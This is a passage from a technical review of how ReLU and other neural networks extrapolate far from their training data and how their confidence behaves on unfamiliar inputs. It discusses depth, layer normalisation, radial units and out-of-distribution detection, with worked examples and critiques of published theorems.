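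- For quadratic functions and sums of cosines or square roots, the networks extrapolated poorly.
- For the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d|, they extrapolated well with some training settings and failed with others.
- For linear functions, they extrapolated well across many settings.

Networks of any depth had to fail far from the data on the first group, because none of its targets is linear along every ray. The sum of absolute values is the most interesting case for depth because it is linear along every ray from the origin and one hidden layer of 2d units can represent it exactly. Whether a network learns the correct outer slopes therefore depends on training. The plotted errors combine results from networks with one and three hidden layers, so we can't tell whether depth contributed to the failures.

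They tested the version of each network from the training epoch with the lowest validation error. The validation data came from the same range as the training data, so this choice could not have favoured the correct slopes either.

For linear targets, they also removed directions from the training data, for example by making some of the inputs always positive. The errors were then much larger than when the data covered every direction, as Theorem 2 would suggest. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. In both cases, the data lacks some combinations of features, so a flexible model can extrapolate incorrectly.

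### Depth with other activation functions

Xu and colleagues compared depths directly, but with the activation function z² instead of ReLU. They trained networks on quadratic targets with inputs between −1 and 1, then tested them on inputs between −5 and 5. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but those with three did not.

The reason is that one hidden layer of squares gives a polynomial of degree 2, which matches the target, while three layers give a polynomial of degree 8. Suppose training leaves an extra term of 0.001·x⁸. This term adds an error of only 0.001 at x = 1, which is easy to miss, but at x = 5 it adds about 391 to a target of 25.

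ReLU networks are piecewise linear at any depth, so extra layers can change their outer slopes but cannot make the output grow quadratically or faster. The result for squares therefore doesn't apply to ReLU networks, but it does show that extra layers can make a network extrapolate wrongly where a shallower one is correct.

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, report that depth had no apparent effect on extrapolation in physics-informed networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation by being penalised wherever their output violates the equation. They trained the networks on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them on times from 0.5 to 1. Once a network had essentially no error inside the training range, adding layers or units, training for longer, or using more samples did not appear to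 affect its error outside that range.

Accuracy did depend on the equation. A network with four layers of 50 tanh units extrapolated almost perfectly for a diffusion-reaction equation, but its relative error became much larger for Burgers' equation, which describes a simple fluid flow. Fesser and colleagues link poor extrapolation to solutions whose mix of frequencies shifts over time. In the equations where networks extrapolated well, all frequencies faded in the same proportions.

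Network size still mattered for fitting. When the solutions were built from a wider range of frequencies, only larger networks extrapolated well. This is consistent with the first finding, since a network too small to learn the solution inside the training range can hardly extrapolate it.

The evidence on depth is thin, however. Fesser and colleagues report the result for layers in one sentence, and the plots beside it vary the training time and the number of samples instead. Their networks used tanh and sine activations. ReLU would not suit most of these equations because they contain second derivatives, and the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists. The test range also extended beyond the training data by only the length of the training range, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour at great distances.

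## Do deeper classifiers stay active and confident far from the data?

The answer depends on whether an input is far from the data because of its magnitude or because it shows something unfamiliar. As an input grows along a ray, activations in the first hidden layer grow too, and confidence nearly always tends to 1 at any depth. If the input shows something unfamiliar but its magnitude stays the same, the later layers of a trained classifier usually respond more weakly and its confidence usually drops. It is unclear whether extra layers make this drop larger. In one experiment that varied the number of layers, confidence was a worse way to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones in deeper ReLU classifiers.

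### Predictions that approach a constant

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become more unlike the training data, a network's predictions become more alike and often approach the best constant guess. This is the prediction with the lowest average training loss among all predictions that ignore the input. It depends on the task and the loss:

| Task | Loss | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|
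| Classify the input | Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss | The frequency of each class |
| Predict the reward for each possible answer | Squared error | The average reward for each answer |
| Predict a number and its uncertainty | Gaussian negative log-likelihood | The mean and spread of the targets |

In the reward task, naming the correct class earns 1, naming a wrong class earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward is therefore 0.1·1 − 0.9·4 = −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for abstaining.

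The main experiments used eight training datasets, counting the two BREEDS datasets separately:

| Training data | Network | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet20 | The same kinds of photographs with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | ResNet50 | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product images | ResNet50 | Photographs, clip art and art |
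| BREEDS, living and non-living things | ResNet18 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Skin lesions | ResNet34 | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace faces | A VGG-style convolutional network | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | DistilBERT, a transformer for text | Reviews by other users |

For all three losses, predictions generally moved closer to the best constant guess as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data.

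Classification alone is weak evidence for this pattern. If all classes are equally common, the best constant guess gives each the same probability, and so does any classifier whose scores shrink to zero. The other tasks can distinguish these two explanations. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger variance on shifted inputs, which shrinking outputs would not explain. The reward networks moved towards −3.5 for each class, so they abstained more often as the shift grew.

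The Amazon result is less convincing because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that were misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone could bring predictions closer to the constant.

Predictions can also move toward the best constant guess but remain far from it. On noise images, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 82.5%, whereas the best constant guess would give each class 10%.

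Kang and colleagues report two exceptions: adversarial images, made by changing MNIST digits in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and photographs of faces with impulse noise. Both changes increased the activations and moved the predictions away from the constant. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Impulse noise also adds contrast while blur removes it, so the two corruptions may have changed the input's magnitude in opposite directions. Rescaling the corrupted images to the same magnitude would test this.

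### What happens from layer to layer

To explain the pattern, Kang and colleagues studied networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rotated the MNIST digits and added noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, then compared the size of each layer's weighted sums, excluding biases, on these shifted inputs and on the training inputs. In the later layers, the sums shrank as the shift grew, and the deeper the layer, the more they shrank.

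Rotation barely changes the length of an image, and added noise normally increases it, so smaller inputs don't explain the shrinkage. The pattern also appeared in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. It persisted in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. (Both methods rescale activations inside the network.)

The proposed cause is that trained weight matrices have approximately low rank, so each one stretches a few directions of its input and shrinks the rest to almost nothing. Training inputs produce activations that lie mostly in the directions the next layer stretches, while shifted inputs produce activations that lie more in the directions it shrinks. Kang and colleagues measured the share of each representation that lay in the strongest directions of the next weight matrix and found that it fell as the shift grew.

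A random vector of 512 numbers has on average only 10/512, or about 2%, of its squared length in any given set of ten perpendicular directions. With two numbers, a single direction holds half of the squared length on average. A classifier with two inputs, like the diamond, is therefore much less able to filter out unfamiliar inputs.

When little of the signal gets through, the biases determine the output. Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer, so the remaining layers processed only the biases. The output was close to the best constant guess, both for a classifier and for a reward network.

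Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain how weaker activations lower confidence. If z is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and wᵢ holds the output weights of class i, the score of that class, apart from its bias, is

wᵢ·z = |wᵢ|·|z|·cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. Halving |z| has the same effect as dividing all scores by 2 before the softmax. In trained networks, the weight vectors of different classes have similar lengths and point in roughly evenly spread directions. With three classes, weight vectors of length 1 and angles of 120° between them, this gives:

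| Direction of z | Length of z | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Along one class's weights | 4 | 99.5% |
| Along one class's weights | 2 | 90.9% |
| Along one class's weights | 1 | 69.1% |
| Midway between two classes | 4 | 49.9% |

Unfamiliar inputs can therefore lower confidence by producing short vectors or unusual combinations of activations. Pearce and colleagues observed both tendencies in ResNet18. They also report that ranking inputs by softmax confidence gives an AUROC between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

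A decline from layer to layer within one network does not show that a deeper network filters more, because training could spread the same total filtering over more layers. Pearce and colleagues associate the effect with deeper networks, but they also mention more complex tasks, and depth and task complexity often increase together.

### What the theorem about deep networks proves

Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified network with L weight matrices (L − 1 hidden layers), ReLU activations and no biases. It separates two classes, labelled 1 and −1, by the sign of its output f(x), and every input has length at most 1. Training uses gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps to minimise the exponential loss exp(−y·f(x)), where y is the label.

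Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training makes the weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle. According to earlier work, these proportions match those of a candidate solution to the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights while keeping y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. The proof assumes that this candidate is the best solution overall, although gradient descent does not guarantee this.

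The proof then compares two norms of each weight matrix, its largest stretch ‖W‖ and its Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They are equal only if the matrix has rank one, so that it responds to a single direction of its input. Two constraints keep the norms close in a deep network:

- The stretches must multiply to at least 1, because inputs of length at most 1 have to produce outputs of size at least 1.
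- The sum of squared weights cannot exceed that of a network that copies a shallower solution and carries its output unchanged through the additional layers.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the matrices become nearly rank one as depth and width grow. If an unfamiliar input misses the favoured direction in any layer, its output should then be small. Up to a constant factor, their bound on the average size of the output is

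C₀·(ε + C₂^(−1/L)·√((L + 1)/L))

Here ε limits how much of the representation lies in the favoured direction, and C₀ limits the product of the stretches. As L grows, the second term in the bracket tends to 1, so the bound tends to C₀(ε + 1). But C₀ already limits the size of the output for any input of length at most 1, so the bound gives no further information about very deep networks.

An intermediate step contains a tighter expression that tends to 0, but this depends on a mistake. In the limit of many layers, the copying argument gives ‖W‖_F ≤ √2·‖W‖. The proof then absorbs the √2 into a constant that it raises to the power 1/L, so its effect disappears as L grows. If the √2 is kept, the tighter expression tends to 1 as well. The √2 arises because the copying network needs two units per layer to carry a score of either sign, one for ReLU(f) and one for ReLU(−f). The argument therefore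 supports the idea that a few directions dominate the weights, but it does not prove that the response to unfamiliar inputs vanishes with depth.

The theorem also does not establish whether unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, based on their measurements.

In a network whose only bias is at the output, training moves that bias in the direction given by the sum of the labels of the training examples with the smallest margins. If those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole dataset, the bias gets the same sign as the best constant guess, but not the same size. With 90% positive labels, the best constant output under the exponential loss is ½·ln 9, or about 1.1, while the bias keeps growing as training continues.

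### Two meanings of "far" in one network

Pearce and colleagues note that Hein and colleagues use "far from the training data" to describe scaled-up inputs αx. Pearce and colleagues use "far" to describe unfamiliar image datasets whose pixel values stay within the usual limits. Kang and colleagues' theorem excludes large inputs. The networks it covers have no biases, so scaling an input by t also scales the output by t.

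A small classifier shows that one network can behave in both ways. Suppose that it has three inputs, that a typical red training example is (1, 0, 0) and a typical blue one (0, 1, 0), and that the third input is zero throughout training. Each hidden layer has three units, which pass on the first two numbers unchanged and halve the third. If no input is negative, ReLU changes nothing. From the last hidden layer's outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, the network computes the red score minus the blue score as

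5·(h₁ − h₂ + h₃)

The red example gets a difference of 5, which means 99.3% confidence, at every depth. The unfamiliar input (0, 0, 1) has the same length and is perpendicular to both training examples. It loses half its length in each layer:

| Hidden layers | Length in the last hidden layer | Confidence | Scale needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 92.4% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 77.7% | 5.5 |
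| 4 | 0.063 | 57.7% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 50.1% | about 1,400 |

If we multiply the red example by 10 instead, its length is 10 in every layer and the difference is 50, so the probability of blue is about 2·10⁻²². Larger multiples increase the activations and the confidence further. The classifier also becomes confident about the unfamiliar input once it is large enough, as the last column shows. Filtering only means that a larger input is needed.

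Biases determine the network's prediction once the filter has removed the signal. If 90% of the training examples are red, an output bias of ln 9, or about 2.2, makes the ten-layer network assign the unfamiliar input a 90% probability of being red, which is the best constant guess.

If each layer removed the third number completely, inputs of the form (0, 0, t) would keep a confidence of 50% at any distance. As with the earlier exceptions to the high-confidence theorem, a slight tilt away from this direction is enough to raise the confidence, which is 99.995% at (2, 0, 200).

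Hein and colleagues' four trained classifiers were less confident on noise images than on ordinary ones, but scaling the noise up far enough made them almost fully confident.

Rocha and colleagues try to reconcile the two findings differently, arguing that softmax outputs cannot diverge, that normalisation layers limit activations, and that in high dimensions the output depends on little more than the biases once the input is far enough away. These points don't explain why the two findings differ. Softmax probabilities can still tend to 1, and Kang and colleagues found the same trends without normalisation. The images that Hein and colleagues scaled had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and biases normally lose influence with distance along a ray.

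*Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, common uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers converge to a fixed level as a single input feature grows in magnitude and the others stay fixed. That level can reflect complete certainty or a tie between classes.

In the halving example, depth helps only because each added layer, by assumption, filters as strongly as the ones before it. In very wide networks in the NTK regime, layers instead make directions more alike, so the response to an input perpendicular to a single training example is twice as large with ten hidden layers as with one. Whether depth suppresses or strengthens the response to unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how training changes the weights.

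### Later layers do not always respond less

In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images can strongly activate the last block (a small group of layers with a shortcut around it). *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) found that the block before it separated familiar and unfamiliar images much better, with smaller activations for the unfamiliar ones.

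They turned this into a detection method. To choose a block without any real OOD images, they cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles, and picked the block whose activations fell most on these jigsaw puzzles. The table shows the average false-positive rate at 95% over six OOD datasets:

| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | Activations of the chosen block |
|---|---|---|
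| VGG11 | 64.8% | 39.3% |
| ResNet18 | 50.6% | 25.7% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | 41.5% | 13.5% |

On photographs of places, the rate for ResNet18 got worse, rising from 60.7% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the method works best on visually simple images such as house numbers, so activation size may partly reflect how complex an image is.

The best block also varied across the six networks that Yu and colleagues studied. It was the last in two, the second-to-last in three and the third-to-last in one. This complicates the layer trend that Kang and colleagues report but doesn't directly contradict it, because the two groups measured different quantities. Yu and colleagues measured activations after setting negative values to zero, which include the effect of biases, while Kang and colleagues measured weighted sums without biases. A block can produce large activations that contribute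 little to the next layer's weighted sums.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) had already proposed looking at earlier layers. It argues that the last hidden layer learns only the features that separate the known classes, so it is poorly suited to recognising inputs outside those classes.

Small activations can make OOD images harder to detect. Some detectors measure the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the training features adjusted for how much those features vary in each direction. In a test in *Mahalanobis++* (2025), scaling the features of OOD images to about half their length made such a detector classify all of them as in-distribution. The same scaling would normally lower softmax confidence. The paper also reports feature norms that violate the basic assumption of norm-based detectors, and suggests that those methods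 may need special training.

### Adding layers to fixed features

Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) varied classifier depth in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers with one to four layers (zero to three hidden layers, if their count includes the output layer) on features of CIFAR-10 images. The features came from CLIP, a large pretrained image model whose weights they kept fixed. They then used softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from images in similar and very different datasets.

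As the number of layers increased, the AUROC of the ReLU classifiers fell. Classifiers built from radial units, which respond only near learned points, improved slightly. Khanna and colleagues give the values for each depth only in a plot, but a separate comparison on the same features shows how much information confidence can lose:

| Detector on CLIP features | AUROC, similar datasets | AUROC, very different datasets | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
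|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.7% | 76.6% | 95.9% |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 90.7% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Radial network with four layers | 95.8% | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The fixed features evidently contain enough information to recognise most unfamiliar images, since the nearest-neighbour method uses only those features. Softmax confidence discards much of that information.

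Khanna and colleagues suggest that the cause may be feature collapse, in which layers map unfamiliar inputs to the same representations as one of the training classes instead of filtering them towards zero. This keeps confidence high. Consistent with this, Pearce and colleagues found in diagnostic experiments that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the last hidden layer caused more detection failures than extrapolation into high-confidence regions did.

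Every classifier received the same CLIP features, so differences in pretraining or image processing cannot explain the trend. But Khanna and colleagues don't report matching the classifiers' parameter counts or training losses, so the deeper classifiers may have larger scores simply because they fit the training data more closely. The depth experiment also used only one training dataset and one feature extractor. Because CLIP is itself a deep network, the experiment compares small additions to a deep network rather than entire shallow and deep networks.

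Rounding may have contributed to the decline. The supplement to *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* lists a false-positive rate of exactly 100% for softmax confidence in 14 of 16 comparisons, even where the AUROC is 90%. This would happen if the rate is the share of ordinary images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, and if more than 5% of the OOD images have a confidence that rounds to exactly 1. The threshold would then have to be 1, so the detector would flag every ordinary image.

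These ties also affect the AUROC, which counts a tied pair as half correct. If 60% of ordinary images and 20% of OOD images round to 1, then 12% of all pairs are tied, and the AUROC can lose up to 6 percentage points. Deeper classifiers with larger scores would produce more ties. Ranking images by the top score's lead over the next-highest score, instead of by the rounded probability, would show how much of the decline remains.

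Yu and colleagues' results for softmax confidence don't show the same decline. Average AUROC was 88.7% for VGG11, 91.9% for ResNet18 and 91.8% for the 28-layer WideResNet. But VGG11 has no shortcuts and the WideResNet is far wider than the ResNet18, so these differences can't be attributed to depth either.

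## What changes distant behaviour more than added layers do?

A normalisation layer, a different kind of unit or an extra output class can change a network's behaviour far from its training data more reliably than extra hidden layers can. A deeper ReLU network still becomes linear far enough along any ray. A second hidden layer allows the output to level off, but nothing in ordinary training particularly favours that outcome. Most experiments on the alternatives kept depth fixed, so the comparison with depth is based mainly on theory.

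| Change | Effect far from the data | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | The output stays bounded | At every distance |
| Extra class with a squared score | No original class approaches 100% confidence | At every distance |
| One layer of radial units | All classes become almost equally likely | Beyond a distance we can calculate |
| Training for low confidence on noise | Confidence falls on noise and some other unfamiliar images | Only for valid pixel values, and without proof |
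| Sigmoid or tanh units | The output stays bounded | At every distance |
| GELU units | The output grows as in a ReLU network | At every distance |

### How layer normalisation cancels distance

Layer normalisation takes the weighted sums z₁, z₂, … in one layer, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − μ)/σ

The network recomputes μ and σ for every input, so if all the sums grow tenfold, μ and σ do too, and the result stays the same.

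Suppose three first-layer units have the sums t + 3, 2t and 6t at distance t along some ray. The network applies ReLU to each sum and adds the results.

| t | Sums | Normalised sums | Output without normalisation | Output with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 6 | 0, −1.22, 1.22 | 12 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 13, 20, 60 | −0.87, −0.53, 1.40 | 93 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 103, 200, 600 | −0.92, −0.47, 1.39 | 903 | 1.39 |

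The first-layer sums still grow without limit along a ray, but the later layers receive only the sums' relative sizes. These depend on the ray's direction, so a classifier's distant decision regions can still be cones.

A normalised vector of m numbers has a Euclidean length of at most √m, and later layers with fixed weights can only stretch it by a limited factor. The output of a finite network is therefore bounded at any depth, as long as no shortcut bypasses the normalisation.

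Rashid and colleagues point out that bounded class scores also keep confidence from tending to 1, though it can still be very high. Batch normalisation, a related method, does not limit confidence in this way. At test time it normally uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training, so a distant input stays large.

### How large the output can get

The bound from this argument depends on the trained weights, and it can be enormous. Take a layer with the four sums 1,000,000, x, −x and −1,000,000. Their mean is 0, and σ is about 707,107 as long as x is much smaller than a million. If the next layer multiplies by 707,107, the network computes

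x/√(1 + (x/1,000,000)²)

This follows x to within 0.5% up to 100,000 and levels off only near a million. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) uses a similar construction to prove that, for any given limit, some weights that fit the training data produce outputs above it.

The main theorem therefore applies to a fully connected network trained to convergence in the NTK regime. It also assumes that the matrix of kernel values between training inputs has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero. If the network has at least one normalisation layer, in any position, its output averaged over random initialisations is bounded across all inputs.

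The proof shows that the kernel K(x, x) never exceeds a constant C. In an ordinary ReLU network, K(x, x) grows with distance, partly because the activations grow and partly because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input. Normalisation removes the growth in the later activations and divides the gradients of earlier weights by σ, which grows as fast as those gradients.

The formula that Ziomek and colleagues print for the bound needs a correction. It grows with the square root of the largest target, but doubling every target doubles the average prediction. For n training examples with targets yᵢ, the standard kernel argument gives

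|average output| ≤ max|yᵢ|·√(nC/λ)

so their conclusion still holds. The bound can be very loose, because λ is tiny when two training inputs nearly coincide. They also prove that without normalisation, there are training sets for which the average output grows without limit.

### What one normalisation layer did in experiments

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on samples from a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with normalisation levelled off soon after it. Which hidden layer had the normalisation made little difference.

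They also used nine physical and chemical features to predict a measure of structural deviation in proteins. The training proteins had surface areas below 20,000 square ångströms, and the extrapolation test used larger ones. The table gives the R² of the predictions, averaged over ten seeds:

| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| The same with normalisation, in three placements | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
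| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

XGBoost sums the outputs of decision trees, so its predictions are also bounded, but it did worst on the larger proteins. Boundedness alone therefore doesn't explain why normalisation helped.

In a third experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs, using four of a dataset's five ethnicity labels, and tested them on the fifth. R² on the fifth group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first of two hidden layers and 0.42 with normalisation before both. Networks without normalisation did worse. The faces in the fifth group are unfamiliar, but their input values are not unusually large, so a theorem about distance does not directly explain the improvement.

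### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues give a classifier one more class, which stands for unfamiliar inputs. If the last hidden layer's outputs are h₁, …, h_d, the extra class has the score

w₁h₁² + … + w_d·h_d² + b

where every weight is positive. Far along a ray, the outputs h normally grow in proportion to t, so the ordinary scores grow like t and the extra score like t².

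For example, suppose a network has a single output h and scores "red" as 5h, "blue" as 0 and the extra class as 0.01h² − 10. At h = 10, red scores 50 and the extra class scores −9. The extra class overtakes red only at about h = 502, so a small weight on h² can delay the remedy considerably.

Rashid and colleagues prove that with finite weights, the probability of an original class never tends to 1, whatever network produces h. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable in almost every direction. They assume that no two of the outputs h have the same slope along the ray. Two units that are off would violate this assumption, but the proof requires only one output that keeps growing.

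Some networks don't meet even this weaker requirement. The second-layer unit of the capped diamond outputs zero everywhere outside the diamond, so an extra class built on it would have a constant score there. Layer normalisation just before the last ReLU would also stop the growth that the squared score relies on.

In the experiments, the extra class learned from 300,000 unrelated images. The distant test inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000. The table shows the false-positive rate at 95% for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

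| Classifier | Distant noise | Unfamiliar images and ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 51.1% |
| Extra class with an ordinary linear score | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with a squared score | 0% | 6.0% |

The 20% rate has a reported error of 20 percentage points, which is consistent with one run failing completely and four succeeding. Squaring made the result reliable far from the training data, and the rate was also 0% for the four other training datasets. The linear score worked equally well on inputs within the normal pixel range, so the improvement in that range comes from adding an extra class and training it on unrelated images.

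### Units that respond only near the data

A radial unit computes exp(−γ|x − c|²), which is 1 at its centre c and fades in every direction. The width of the response depends on γ. Hein and colleagues consider a classifier with one layer of such units, one centred on each training point, and K classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their output weights, and let A be the largest of these totals. If the distance r from an input to the nearest training point satisfies

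r² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K.

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all probabilities lie between 9% and 11% once the input is 2.64 from the nearest training point. Making the output weights a hundred times larger would increase this distance only to 3.40. This guarantee is based on distance from the training data, unlike the results for rays from the origin.

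Stacking radial layers can make a network confident far from its training data. Khanna and colleagues found that training placed centres near every class but one. Inputs from the remaining class produced values near zero in each layer until a unit centred at zero, near the end of the network, responded to them. Inputs far from all the data also produced zeros, so the network assigned them to that class with high confidence.

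To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues pass a confidence value from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies it by the layer's strongest activation and by a recovery factor of 1.05, with a cap, and the result scales down the activations in the next layer. If the strongest activation in the first of four layers is 0.001, activations of 1 in the other three can raise the final confidence to only 0.00116. They also had to penalise very wide units, because training otherwise created units that responded almost everywhere.

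For fixed weights, the first layer's activations fade as the input moves far from the training data in any direction, so the confidence in every class tends to zero. A four-layer network of this kind classified more than 97.5% of MNIST test digits correctly. Its confidence separated digits from images of clothing and from Japanese characters with an AUROC of 0.95 in each case.

Khanna and colleagues report that gradients vanish as the number of radial layers increases, so for harder images they put the radial layers on top of a pretrained network. The guarantee then applies to distances between features rather than images, so it can still fail for images if the pretrained network's features collapse.

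### Training for low confidence on artificial images

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training alone. Half of each training batch consisted of blurred noise images, and the loss penalised the network's highest class probability on them. A stronger version searched around each noise image, changing pixels by up to 0.3, and penalised the most confident result it found. The table gives average confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

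| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Neither version made the classifier noticeably less accurate. Both reduced confidence on house numbers but not on photographs similar to the training images.

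The result is still a ReLU network, so the high-confidence theorem applies. With the stronger version, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. For MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3·10¹⁵, which suggests that the class scores have almost identical outer slopes. Training can apparently produce such slopes when it rewards low confidence on some examples.

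The method is meant for inputs with a limited range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, but it guarantees nothing for them either. After Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to this range, the CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 3.4% of the images, down from 99.9%. For the house-number network, the share fell only to 50.2%.

### Other activation functions

GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, so the difference divided by t approaches zero as t grows. A GELU network of any depth therefore has the same far-field function as a ReLU network with the same weights.

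A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network does too. But of the 15 GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained, only the one whose input weights were all positive did. The other 14 grew without limit on both sides. Two units with opposite input weights are enough to produce this:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·erf(x/√2)

where erf is the error function. Beyond x = ±4 the sum is practically |x|.

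Sigmoid and tanh units never output more than 1 in absolute value, so a network whose last hidden layer consists of them cannot output more, in absolute value, than the sum of the absolute values of its output weights and bias. Rocha and colleagues also trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the target reaches 9. The output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so a plateau need not match the values at the edge of the data or the plateau on the other side.

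### When a bounded prediction is wrong

Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, tested three activation functions on a building that sinks 100·(1 − exp(−t/2)) millimetres into the soil over t years. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units and learned from 20 observations in the first two years. All three fitted the observations to within about 2 to 3 mm.

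| Activation function | Prediction for year 10 | Typical error, years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 290 mm | 104 mm |
| Tanh or sigmoid | 60 to 61 mm | 32 mm |
| True value | 99.3 mm | |

The ReLU network's prediction implies settlement of about 28 mm per year after year 2. The true rate at that point was only 18 mm per year, which would have given about 210 mm by year 10 if it had continued. The bounded networks had smaller errors, but their predictions for year 10 were below the 63 mm that the building had already sunk by year 2. The true settlement levels off, as these networks do, but they still put the plateau at the wrong height.

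If a target grows without limit, so does the error of any bounded prediction. On Ziomek and colleagues' straight-line data, the ordinary ReLU network correctly continued the trend, while the normalised networks levelled off. The researchers acknowledge that stable extrapolation is not always correct.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant prediction can be more dangerous than a diverging one because it arouses less suspicion. An engineer who has watched the settlement slow down would probably question a forecast of 290 mm sooner than one of 60 mm.

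Low confidence can also be a mistake. If a camera fault multiplies every pixel value in a photograph of a cat by 1,000, the photograph still shows a cat. A classifier without biases would assign it the same class as the original, while one with a squared extra score would probably reject it.
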